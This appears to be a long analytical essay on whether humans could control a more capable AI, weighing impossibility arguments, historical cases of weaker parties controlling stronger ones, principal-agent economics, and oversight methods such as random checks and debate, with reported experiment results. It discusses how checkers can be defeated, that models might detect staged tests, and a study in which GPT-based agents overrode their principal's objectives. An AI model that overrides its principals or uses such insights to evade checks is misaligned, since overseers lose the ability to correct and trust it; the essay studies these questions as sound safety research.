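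A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows why predicting a player's moves differs from predicting the result of the game. Imagine that you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and that another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse than before, because it has probably found something you missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue should make you expect to do better. You can forecast the result against Deep Blue because you know its goal and how well it plays.

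This is a good reply to the claim that people can know nothing useful about a more intelligent agent, but it's less reassuring than it sounds. In chess, the weaker player foresees her own defeat. In a friendlier example on Read the Sequences, a site that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, a local friend drives a visitor to the airport. The visitor can't predict the turns but knows where they will end up, because he and the driver want the same thing. If the grid operator doesn't know the storm planner's goals, she can foresee only that it will probably achieve them. Whether a surprising step 600 is a good or bad sign therefore depends on whether the planner shares her goals.

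An agent's limits also let us predict some things it won't do. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. Likewise, the operator can be sure that a planner with no connection to the breakers won't open one directly, even if she can't predict any of its plan. She can be less certain about what it will persuade her to do.

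Yampolskiy quotes Vinge's principle himself, and his 2019 paper draws the modest conclusion that perfectly safe AI is impossible but people can still aim for safer AI.

### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy also compares his "Disobey!" paradox to the sentence Kurt Gödel used to prove his incompleteness theorem. According to the theorem, any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor refuted within it. Haider takes the comparison further and argues that such orders reveal a flaw in the structure of explicit control.

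But the comparison with Gödel suggests the opposite. A paradoxical order doesn't stop an agent from obeying "Halt", just as Gödel's theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving that 2 + 2 = 4. The order "Disobey!" is paradoxical only when it applies to itself. If it refers to the next order, an agent can obey it by ignoring that next order. An overseer can avoid the problem by using a fixed set of commands, such as halt, resume and restore, none of which mentions obedience.

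Self-reference is a real problem in the proofs about checkers, where a program runs the checker on itself and then acts contrary to the result. The overseen program creates that contradiction, so the overseer can't prevent it by choosing her words carefully. With the order "Disobey!", the overseer creates the contradiction herself and can avoid it by not giving the order.

Ordinary orders can conflict in a more troublesome way. Suppose the operator tells the planner to keep every hospital supplied and never to overload a line, and the storm makes it impossible to do both. If the planner chooses which order to break, it makes a decision that should have been hers. She can prevent this by ranking her orders or by telling the planner to stop and ask. Neither will cover every case, especially when there's no time to ask, but engineers and lawyers routinely deal with conflicting rules without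 concluding that rules are impossible.

### Counting disturbances and responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety is more useful because it sets a numerical limit on how well a regulator can keep something steady when the regulator has fewer responses than there are disturbances.

Suppose a disturbance can raise the voltage on a line by any whole number from 1 to 8 units, and the operator has only two responses, to do nothing or to subtract 4. Her best policy is to do nothing about rises of 1 to 4 and subtract 4 from the larger ones. The line then ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 units too high. No choice of two fixed corrections would leave fewer than four possible results, because one of them has to deal with at least four of the eight rises, and the same correction applied to four different rises gives four different results. In general,

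number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

| Possible disturbances | Available responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

Now suppose the disturbances are an agent's possible outputs and the responses are its overseer's. An overseer with two responses can't hold an agent with eight possible outputs to a single outcome. She can match the agent by acquiring six more responses or by restricting it to two outputs, as in the last row. Restricting the agent is often much easier, and she loses nothing if the six removed outputs were all useless or dangerous, but they may include the agent's best idea.

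Yampolskiy argues that this balance is impossible for a general intelligence. The real world presents nearly endless possibilities, so the agent needs an enormous variety of responses to act safely. Its overseers need it to have few, but they can't limit its creative outputs without taking that variety away. This is probably the most precise version of the dilemma.

However, the overseer rarely needs one exact outcome. If the equipment on the line tolerates up to 4 extra units, her two responses are enough for all eight rises. She can accept any of the many grid states that would keep every hospital supplied.

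She may also have one response that works against every disturbance. If she disconnects the line, its voltage drops to zero however much it had risen. The law in this simple form assumes that the same response to different disturbances gives different results, which isn't true of disconnecting the line. Similarly, a working halt command stops any plan, including one she never imagined, though she has to give it in time and loses whatever good the plan would have done. The law is also about the variety of available responses, not intelligence. A simple machine with a thousand settings has more variety than a genius with two buttons, so the law doesn't support the claim that the more intelligent party will be in control.

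In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby made the related argument that a regulator cannot be perfect if it learns about disturbances only from its own errors, because without errors it would lose the information it needs. An overseer who learns of an agent's faults only when something goes wrong has the same limitation. Such a regulator can still perform well. A thermostat responds only after the room has drifted from the right temperature, yet it keeps the room comfortable. Relying on errors is a much worse method when the first one could be fatal.

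### What a good regulator has to model

Roger Conant and Ashby later proved the good regulator theorem. As Yampolskiy quotes it, a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share a structure. He infers that people would have to model a superintelligence to control it, and says they can't.

The proof assumes that the regulator can see what state the system is in. Suppose the best possible regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways. Both responses must lead to the same outcome, because otherwise dropping one of them would make the outcomes steadier. The regulator can therefore drop either one and become simpler without making the outcomes less steady. This leaves a rule that gives one response for each state, which is the "model" in the theorem.

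That kind of model can be very simple. The operator's rule for the line (subtract 4 if the rise is more than 4) counts as one, although it sorts the eight possible rises into two groups and contains nothing about storms or why the voltage rose. Similarly, an overseer's rule for a superintelligence might be to halt it whenever it tries to reach a certain computer. She would need to detect the attempt reliably, but she wouldn't need to reproduce the thinking behind it. The theorem also describes the best regulator, while most useful regulators are only good enough. It supports Yampolskiy only if every adequate rule for a superintelligence would have to distinguish more states than people can recognise. That might be true, but he would need a separate argument for it.

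### Uncontrollable by definition

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, claims that no theorem about computers is needed to show that people cannot control a superintelligence. He argues that a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than all people, and that anyone who limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. People who limited it would therefore be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than they are, which is a contradiction. He concludes that there is no possible world in which people control a superintelligence.

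The logic is fine, but the claim that only an equal or greater intelligence can set limits doesn't follow from any definition. Rudnick knows that it fails for intelligence in general. For example, a parasitic fungus with no brain takes over an ant's muscles and makes it climb, bite a leaf and die. He therefore restricts the claim to superintelligences, suggesting that above some threshold it might become impossible for a lesser intelligence to set limits. He admits that no one knows why such a threshold would exist, so the crucial premise is a conjecture.

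Rudnick supports this with an analogy to chess. Nobody can beat AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program, in a fair game, and he thinks controlling a superintelligence would be like a game whose only rules are the laws of physics. But he allows that a person might beat AlphaZero by cheating, such as by taking days over each move while the program gets minutes, or by using a stronger computer. The laws of physics don't forbid any of this. An overseer could also set up the board so that she began with all the pieces and the agent had none. Rudnick's comparison assumes that she has no such lasting advantage, though whether she could keep one is an open question.

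He considers two ways people might still limit a superintelligence. They might give it a lasting goal before it became superintelligent, or it might agree to their limits. He answers that neither is "significant" control, which must last as long as the system does, because the system could withdraw its consent, and a cosmic ray could flip a bit in its memory and change its goal. But this shows only that the limit might fail. To prove that control is logically impossible, he would have to show that the limit fails in every possible world, including those where the system never changes its mind and no cosmic ray hits the wrong bit. His standard would also disqualify a controller more intelligent than the superintelligence, since cosmic rays could damage that controller too.

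Someone could still make the conclusion true by defining a superintelligence as a system that people can't control. Under that definition, a machine that cured every disease and always stopped when told to would not be a superintelligence, but people would be just as glad to have it.

### Perfect guarantees and adequate control

The theorems about checkers rule out a general method that is right about every program. Vinge's principle rules out foreseeing every move. Of the two results from cybernetics, one limits how steady a regulator can keep things and the other describes the best regulator. All of these are obstacles to perfect guarantees, but none shows that adequate control is impossible, and the order to disobey and the argument from definition add nothing to them. Requisite variety comes closest to showing it, because it implies that an overseer with few responses must limit what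 the agent can do, accept a range of outcomes or rely on something like an off switch. Having to make that choice is a drawback, possibly a serious one.

The missing guarantee matters more if the agent is working against its overseer. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but watching for 128 steps caught every unsafe program of any length. He then wrote programs designed to defeat particular checkers. At all eight time limits he tried, every checker that did less work than running the program for the whole time limit was wrong about the program designed to defeat it. A superintelligence that wanted to escape would be much more like these programs than like the random ones.

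But one of the losing checkers rejected everything, and it was wrong because the program it rejected would have done no harm. For someone guarding a power grid, rejecting a harmless program is a far better mistake than approving one that causes a blackout. A checker that only ever makes the safer mistake can be safe against an opponent of any intelligence, provided that its rules exclude every harmful program, but it may also reject nearly every useful one.

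An overseer who wants more from the agent has to accept some risk of admitting a harmful program. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people might make the error rate as small as they like, though never zero. But a gatekeeper that judges a million programs a day and wrongly admits one in a million has about a 63% chance of admitting at least one harmful program each day. Whether that is adequate depends on how much harm the program can do before somebody stops it, which no theorem about checkers can determine.

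## Whether weaker parties have ever controlled stronger ones

Real examples might help where theorems don't. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said he didn't know any examples of "more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things", as quoted in Ian Leslie's *FLASHPOINTS #12* (2023). Hinton has since softened the claim. On BBC radio in December 2024 he said there were "very few examples" and named a mother and her baby, according to Common Dreams (2025). In August 2025 he called that pair "the only model we have", according to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*. By November 2026, according to Field's report of his lecture, he was saying there were "not many examples in nature" and comparing the task to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

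A few examples of weaker parties controlling stronger ones suggest only that such control is difficult or that the occasion to try it is rare, whereas a complete lack of examples might suggest that it is impossible.

Stuart Russell makes a similar argument from other species. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line, about ten million years ago according to Campanella's *Which AI Risks Matter?* (2024), and gorillas' survival now depends largely on what people decide. Russell's *gorilla problem*, as quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, is "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell reasons that intelligence gives people power over other species, so people who build superhuman systems will need a way of "retaining power, forever" over those systems.

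David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, told Leslie that Hinton had never defined intelligence. He said a Formula One car is faster than a runner, but not on stairs. Russell himself thinks that no single scale of intelligence fits AI, since a search engine has an excellent memory but can't plan, and a chess program is the reverse. But people outperform gorillas at so many tasks that the comparison hardly needs a scale. Krakauer also wanted to argue only from strong precedents, and suggested firearms and nuclear weapons. Those have no goals of their own, so we can't learn from them what happens when a more capable party disagrees with its controller.

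### Four tests for a precedent

Whether a case is a precedent for controlling a more capable agent depends on four questions:

1. Is the stronger party really more capable, or does it only have more power?
2. Do the two parties' interests conflict?
3. Who decides when they do?
4. How long has the arrangement lasted?

| Weaker and stronger party | More capable? | Conflict? | Who decides? | How long? |
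|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants and parents | Yes, by far | Sometimes | Parents | A few years per child |
| Elected governments and armies | No, but more powerful | Yes | Governments, in stable democracies | Over two centuries in the United States |
| Egypt's sultan and his slave soldiers | No, but more powerful | Yes, after he died | The soldiers | About ten years |
| Shareholders and managers | Yes, at running the firm | Yes | Managers on most days, shareholders at some votes | Four centuries |
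| Citizens and states | Yes, as organisations | Yes | Voters at elections, officials in between | About two centuries in the oldest cases |
| Parasitic fungus and ant | Yes, by far | Yes, fatally | The fungus | Days or weeks per ant, and at least 48 million years in all |
| Brainstem and cortex | Yes | Sometimes | Either, depending on the matter | A lifetime |
| Natural selection and people | Yes, but selection is not an agent | Only loosely | People | Some 300,000 years |

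### Infants and parents

Yampolskiy accepts that babies get much more intelligent adults to serve their interests, but adds that "it is obvious that babies are not in control". He is right by the third test, because the parent decides whether to feed a crying baby or leave it to cry, and can have it vaccinated however much it cries. Some parents in desperate circumstances give their baby up. The Foundling Hospital in London took in nearly 15,000 infants between 1756 and 1760, when it accepted every infant brought to it.

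Infants also depend on their parents less each year, because the capability gap closes as they grow up, whereas people supervising an AI that keeps improving would face a widening gap.

In *Ant Aligned Humans*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines people whose goals serve ants. They are extremely loyal, but the ants have no way of correcting them. The narrator spears an anteater with deep satisfaction, but when the ants begin dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, nobody knows what to do, or even whether to respond.

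### Soldiers and the rulers who pay them

An elected government gives orders to people who have nearly all the weapons. General Douglas MacArthur publicly opposed President Truman's policy in the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him on 11 April 1951. MacArthur commanded a huge force and was very popular at home, yet he gave up his command. No American army has removed a president since the office began in 1789.

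Other governments have done worse. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Individual guards can also turn on the leaders they protect, as two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards did when they killed her on 31 October 1984.

Generals are not much more intelligent than presidents, so the two sides in these cases differ in power but hardly in capability. Civilians keep control partly because an army consists of many people, each of whom needs pay and expects the others to obey the government. A plotter has to persuade enough of them at once without anyone reporting him. If Yampolskiy is right that copies of one AI model might protect each other, an overseer of many copies could not count on one of them to report a plot.

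The Mamluks' masters were in a position closer to that of AI developers, because they chose the Mamluks and trained them to be loyal. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought boys, many of them Turks from the steppe, converted them to Islam and trained them as cavalry. The boys were far from their families and depended on their master for everything. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, built an elite regiment of Mamluks. He died in November 1249, during a crusade led by Louis IX of France, and the regiment helped to defeat the crusaders a few months later. On 2 May 1250 members of the regiment killed his son and heir, Turanshah, who had begun to favour his own followers. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

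The training seems to have worked on the regiment while the sultan was alive. But it made the soldiers loyal to the man who had bought them, and he had needed them to be loyal to his dynasty. Nobody could have told the two loyalties apart until he died. Rulers had also been warned in 861, when Turkish guards killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil in Samarra, but slave soldiers were too useful to give up. The Mamluk sultans themselves kept buying them, and often lost their thrones to one another's regiments.

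### Shareholders, citizens and large organisations

Managers usually know far more about their company than its shareholders do, and may want higher pay or a bigger firm than is good for shareholders. Shareholders can still overrule them. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, opposed management's climate strategy and persuaded other investors to elect three of the fund's candidates to the board.

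That vote had force because courts would have upheld it. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, was supposed to give its shareholders a public account after ten years. Its directors didn't want to, the Dutch government released them from the obligation, and the shareholders could do little except complain.

States and corporations are probably the best candidates for things more capable than a person that people have controlled. Bowkis (2025) argues in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* that they are counterexamples to Hinton's claim, because they combine many people's knowledge and skills to do things no individual could, yet people have guided them mostly to humanity's benefit. In his view, people managed this only by getting a similarly powerful organisation to apply penalties and rewards. Standard Oil, for example, was too strong for its customers to control, but the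 United States government broke it up in 1911. Bowkis infers that people might control advanced AI systems by setting them against each other.

Voters' control over a government can depend heavily on the legislature, as Germany shows. On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag passed a law that let Hitler's cabinet legislate without it. German voters had no means of taking that power back, and the cabinet's power ended only when other states defeated Germany in 1945.

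A state can act only through people, and those people can refuse, which gives citizens another advantage over it. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, some 70,000 demonstrators marched against the East German government while armed units stood ready, and the units did not attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Citizens would not automatically have this advantage over a superintelligence, because it would not be made of people who might have friends in the crowd.

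### Parasites and their hosts

An ant is far more capable than the brainless fungus in Rudnick's example, and their interests conflict sharply, yet the fungus steers the ant to its death. This kind of control has lasted a long time. A fossil leaf from Messel in Germany, about 48 million years old, has bite marks like those infected ants leave today. Other parasites alter their hosts less drastically. Rodents infected with *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats, can lose their fear of the smell of cats.

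Some parasites control hosts far more capable than they are, even though the two are in conflict. This is little reassurance that people could control a superintelligence, partly because of how parasites gained the ability. Countless parasites failed for each one that succeeded, and their hosts evolved no faster than they did. People who needed thousands of failures to learn how to control a superintelligence might not survive the early ones, and the system could change much faster than they could respond.

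The parasites also make almost no use of their hosts' intelligence. The jewel wasp stings a cockroach in the brain, which leaves it able to walk but unwilling to start, then leads it by an antenna to a burrow where the wasp's larva will eat it. The cockroach follows the wasp, but it will never find food that she didn't already know about. Of these cases, parasites fit the dilemma best because they control their hosts almost completely and the hosts produce nothing new.

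### The brain's older parts and natural selection

The human brain may contain a more useful kind of control. Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to AI safety, divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a much simpler steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. On his account, the learning part builds up nearly all of a person's knowledge and plans, while the steering part supplies innate drives such as hunger and pain. If he is right, a simple system directs a very capable one that invents vaccines and writes symphonies.

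When the cortex and its drives conflict, either may win. Hardly anyone can hold their breath until they pass out, because the urge to breathe becomes overwhelming, and the brainstem seems to have final control over breathing. But a person can resist hunger until it kills them. Bobby Sands, an IRA prisoner in Northern Ireland, refused food for 66 days until he died on 5 May 1981. The cortex can also get around its drives, as when people take painkillers or sweeten their coffee without sugar.

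The cortex and the steering part of the brain may not be two separate parties at all. They share a body and die together, and the cortex can't leave or copy itself elsewhere. The steering part also took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. As a design to imitate, this arrangement supports shaping an agent's goals much more than confining the agent.

Writers on AI often use natural selection as a warning about that approach. Selection favoured genes that spread, and many of these gave people tastes, such as those for sex and sweet food, that usually led to surviving children. People later became capable enough to satisfy those tastes without having children. American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, and the average number of children per woman worldwide has since fallen from about five to a little over two.

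This is evidence about how selection shapes goals, not a case of a controller losing control, because natural selection can't want anything or notice a mistake. A process that rewards results can produce an agent that wants something close to those results, and the difference may stay hidden until the agent has new options. The Mamluks' loyalty had a similar flaw, which became apparent when the sultan died.

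### What economists know about clever agents

Economists study these relationships as *principal-agent problems*. A principal delegates work to an agent who has other interests and knows things the principal doesn't. As a result, the agent can often keep some extra benefit, called an *agency rent*. For example, a plumber earns an agency rent by billing three hours for two hours' work.

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used this research to argue against a scenario by Paul Christiano, in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, some come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control of society. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson wrote that nobody studying agency had found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. In most models, agents are perfectly rational and their rents are modest. He expects losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value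 of the work. If an agent worth 100 to its principal costs her 10 in rents and failures, an agent worth 1,000 might cost her 100, leaving her 900 instead of 90. He also doubts that a twelve-year-old king would do better by choosing stupid people to run his kingdom.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered with examples of real boy kings in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. Richard III deposed the twelve-year-old Edward V of England in 1483 after becoming his protector, and in Siam the ten-year-old Athitayawong's chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong thinks economists find modest losses because they study settings where strong institutions punish betrayal, so their results don't show what agents do when they can get away with it.

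A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that these kings were selected for having been deposed. Advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too. Neither Hanson nor Armstrong compared how often children and adults lost their thrones, which would be necessary to learn whether a gap in capability matters. Even then, any difference might be due to children's lack of allies rather than their lack of judgement.

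For *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economics literature extensively and consulted specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. In most models, the two are equally rational or the principal has the advantage, as when a firm exploits its customers' mistakes. Economists had therefore barely studied whether cleverer agents are worse for their principals, and had not found that they are. A reader noted that Carlier and Davidson didn't describe their search, which makes it hard to know what they missed.

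Carlier and Davidson also found that the usual models leave out the most worrying possibility, that the agent does something the principal never thought of. In an example they take from Russell, a machine told to reduce the acidity of the oceans succeeds through a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A model in which the principal knows every available action can't include this. Economists could assume that the principal is unaware of some actions, but Carlier and Davidson thought the disaster would then follow directly from that assumption.

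Hanson replied that real principals are ignorant of a great deal, that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions are obvious, and that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who thinks AI is radically different. His point about ignorance is fair, since employers do manage with agents whose options they only partly understand. It is less clear that they would manage with an agent that could think of thousands of options they had never considered.

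Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't need unusually high agency rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents and build up influence until they had more than people did. The harm would come from what they did afterwards, which models of agency rents don't cover. For example, if an employee saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, the shooting doesn't count as an agency rent.

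Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that an AI can face its own control problem. In his model, one of the few economic models of a stronger agent, control depends mainly on the agent's power rather than its intelligence. An AI refuses to switch on a second AI that specialises in accumulating power, but it will switch on one that only does research, because it can control that one. This supports limiting an AI's power, provided that a research system can't turn its discoveries into power for itself.

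Later work applies the economists' ideas to actual AI systems. In a 2023 experiment, summarised in a comment under Hanson's post, Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task and found that agents based on either model overrode their principal's objectives. Those models were not more capable than people in general, so such a conflict doesn't require a more capable agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) studies AI supervisors that divide work among specialised agents. The problems it describes arise because the agents know more about their tasks than the supervisor does and have goals of their own, which can happen even when agent and supervisor are equally capable. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt calls the economic theory and the law of agency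 robust frameworks for many of the problems that AI agents raise. That may well be true for agents that courts and employers can still hold to account, but it would not be evidence about agents far more capable than their principals.

### How much a missing precedent shows

A lack of successes means little unless people know how many attempts there were. Suppose a weaker party with a serious plan succeeds in controlling a much more capable one 20% of the time. After 50 attempts, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000, so a record of no successes would be strong evidence that 20% is too high. After only three attempts, the chance that all of them failed would be 51%, so the same record would be almost no evidence against the 20% figure.

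Probably no weaker party has ever deliberately tried to control a stronger one across a gap like the one between gorillas and people. Gorillas never chose people's goals, tested early humans before releasing them, or held a switch that could stop them. Their fate shows what can happen when the less capable party makes no arrangements for control, which is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence of how well such arrangements would work.

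The comparison between humans and other apes has limits, even as an example of greater intelligence prevailing. Joe Carlsmith thinks people should be as careful about building more intelligent agents as chimpanzees should be about building humans. But he warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that technology, culture and trade also help explain why people dominate the planet. One person alone in a forest has no great advantage over a gorilla. AI systems, however, start with most of what human culture has written down, so this objection may not reassure anyone for long.

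Carlsmith also points out that people will control many aspects of how they build new agents and how much power they give those agents. Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, goes further, saying that people have "complete freedom" in designing artificial agents. No earlier controller had anything like this advantage over a more capable party. People have successfully bred dogs for thousands of years, but dogs are less capable than their breeders.

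"Complete freedom" is too strong, since the experiments on reward-seeking suggest that developers don't always get the goals they intended. Developers resemble the sultan more than Baumann allows. But they can place copies of a model in thousands of staged situations and go back to an earlier version if it behaves badly, while the sultan had no way to test what the regiment would do after his death. Staged situations are less useful if the model can tell that they are staged.

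The successful human cases are also weaker evidence than they look. MacArthur and Exxon's managers were hardly more intelligent than the people who overruled them, and they needed the cooperation of others who accepted the rules. These cases show that institutions can control a party with more power or more information, but nobody knows whether the same institutions could control one that was more intelligent than everyone in them.

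Yampolskiy writes that there seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can "indefinitely maintain control" over a more intelligent one. That is true, but none of these cases could provide such evidence, because every historical record is finite. For the same reason, there is no evidence that equals can control each other indefinitely. Better evidence about large gaps in capability will probably have to come from experiments in which weak overseers supervise stronger models while failure still does little harm.

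## Whether a weaker overseer, or a chain of them, can check a stronger agent

Most experiments of this kind start from the hope that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some work, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. If all useful work were like this, a weak overseer could keep up with a much stronger agent just by checking its answers.

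Plenty of work isn't like this. If somebody points out a fault in the storm plan, the grid operator can often confirm it quickly, but confirming that the plan has no faults may be as hard as writing a plan, because she has to check every part of it.

### A check that works against any agent

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a very cheap way to check the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose an agent reports that the product of matrices *A* and *B* is *C*, and that each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. By the schoolbook method, each of the million entries in *C* takes 1,000 multiplications, so recomputing *C* takes a billion. Freivalds' test goes like this:

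1. Once the agent has committed itself to *C*, the overseer writes a column *r* of 1,000 entries, tossing a coin to make each one 0 or 1.
2. She multiplies *B* by *r*, then multiplies *A* by the result.
3. She multiplies *C* by *r*.
4. If the two final columns differ, she rejects *C*.

A round multiplies a matrix by a column three times. Each takes a million ordinary multiplications, so a round takes about 3 million. A correct *C* always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time. For a small example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent reports 51 instead of 50.

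| Coin tosses *r* | *A* times (*B* times *r*) | *C* times *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

The error shows up whenever the second toss gives a 1. In larger matrices, two errors can cancel out, but flipping the toss for a wrong entry's column always changes the discrepancy in that entry's row, so at most one of the two outcomes can hide the error. After 20 rounds with fresh tosses, a wrong *C* has less than one chance in a million of passing, and the overseer has done about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

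These odds are the same whether *C* came from a schoolchild or a superintelligence, because intelligence doesn't help anyone guess coin tosses that haven't happened yet. Yampolskiy's rule that a controller must match what it controls is therefore false for this task. The task is unusually convenient, though, because everyone agrees on what the right answer is and a single wrong entry makes at least half of the possible tests fail. A bad step in a storm plan may affect the answer to only one of the thousands of questions the operator could ask.

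### Questioning a stronger party

Since the 1980s computer scientists have studied *interactive proofs*, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has very little. A good interactive proof is *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and *sound*, meaning that even a dishonest prover has at most a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

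Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him again and asks whether she swapped them. He can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they don't. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is below one in a million, so if he gets 20 right, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

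In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a weak verifier can use questions like these to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. However, the method only works on problems stated in exact mathematical terms, and nobody can state most of what people would ask of a superintelligence that way.

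*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, applies a similar idea to questions in ordinary language. One AI argues that the storm plan keeps every hospital supplied. Another, which earns a reward for winning, replies that the children's hospital loses power at step 600. The first AI answers that another line will be feeding the hospital by then, and the second says this line can't carry the load. The operator now only has to look up the line's rating. She can ignore the other 899 steps if she assumes that the opponent would have attacked any worse step.

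Debate relies on several assumptions. The opponent must be able to find the worst flaw and must prefer to expose it rather than cooperate with the first AI, which is often a copy of the same model. It must also be able to reduce the dispute to something the judge can decide, and some false arguments are so complex that an honest opponent can't show where they go wrong. Finally, the judge's mistakes must not consistently favour the false side. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, but this depends on the judges as well as the debaters, so it needs testing.

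### When the checker makes mistakes

The theory of interactive proofs normally assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes when checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a human verifier who sometimes does. In its main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and checks requirements chosen from the list at random.

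Suppose there are 100 requirements, the schedule breaks one of them, and she carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. A check catches the conflict if she draws the right requirement and doesn't slip, so the bad schedule passes with probability at most

1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991.

To bring her chance of accepting the bad schedule below 5%, she needs 332 passed checks, since 0.991^332 is just under 0.05. Each check could also make her reject a good schedule by mistake. She is only guaranteed to accept a good schedule if she never slips, and the chance of that, 0.9^332, is practically zero. Her real chance of accepting it is higher, because not every slip would lead her to reject it, but nobody can promise how much higher. She would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks and catches the conflict 99% of the time if her slips are independent. Random checks are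 worthwhile when each has a good chance of exposing an error, as in Freivalds' test.

Zhang and colleagues also compare Freivalds' test with direct multiplication by a person limited to the same total effort. They assume that she multiplies the matrices correctly 93.8% of the time, so she might accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five rounds of Freivalds' test reduce this to 3.3% and still accept at least 91.1% of correct products. But the result depends on a guess about how demanding direct multiplication is. If it is half as demanding as they assumed, direct multiplication also does well enough.

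In simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers to two sets of questions, without the random checks that the theory requires. The table shows how many of Sonnet's first answers Haiku accepted without revision.

| Question set | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
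| Humanity's Last Exam, harder questions | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |

Haiku's approval helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the first set, but not on the harder second set. When Zhang and colleagues instructed Sonnet to defend wrong answers on the first set, Haiku accepted only 6% to 9% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still a useful judge of GPT-5.5 on the harder set, accepting 73% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones. This suggests that questioning works until the questions become too hard for the questioner, although these are single runs and the pairs of models differ in more than one way.

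### Weaker judges in debates

Earlier experiments on debate had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but it helped less reliably when nothing was hidden. Someone overseeing a superintelligence could easily be in the second position, able to read the entire plan but unable to tell whether it works.

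Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested that harder case on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and another copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the proposer defended its solution to the same judge without a critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

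| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
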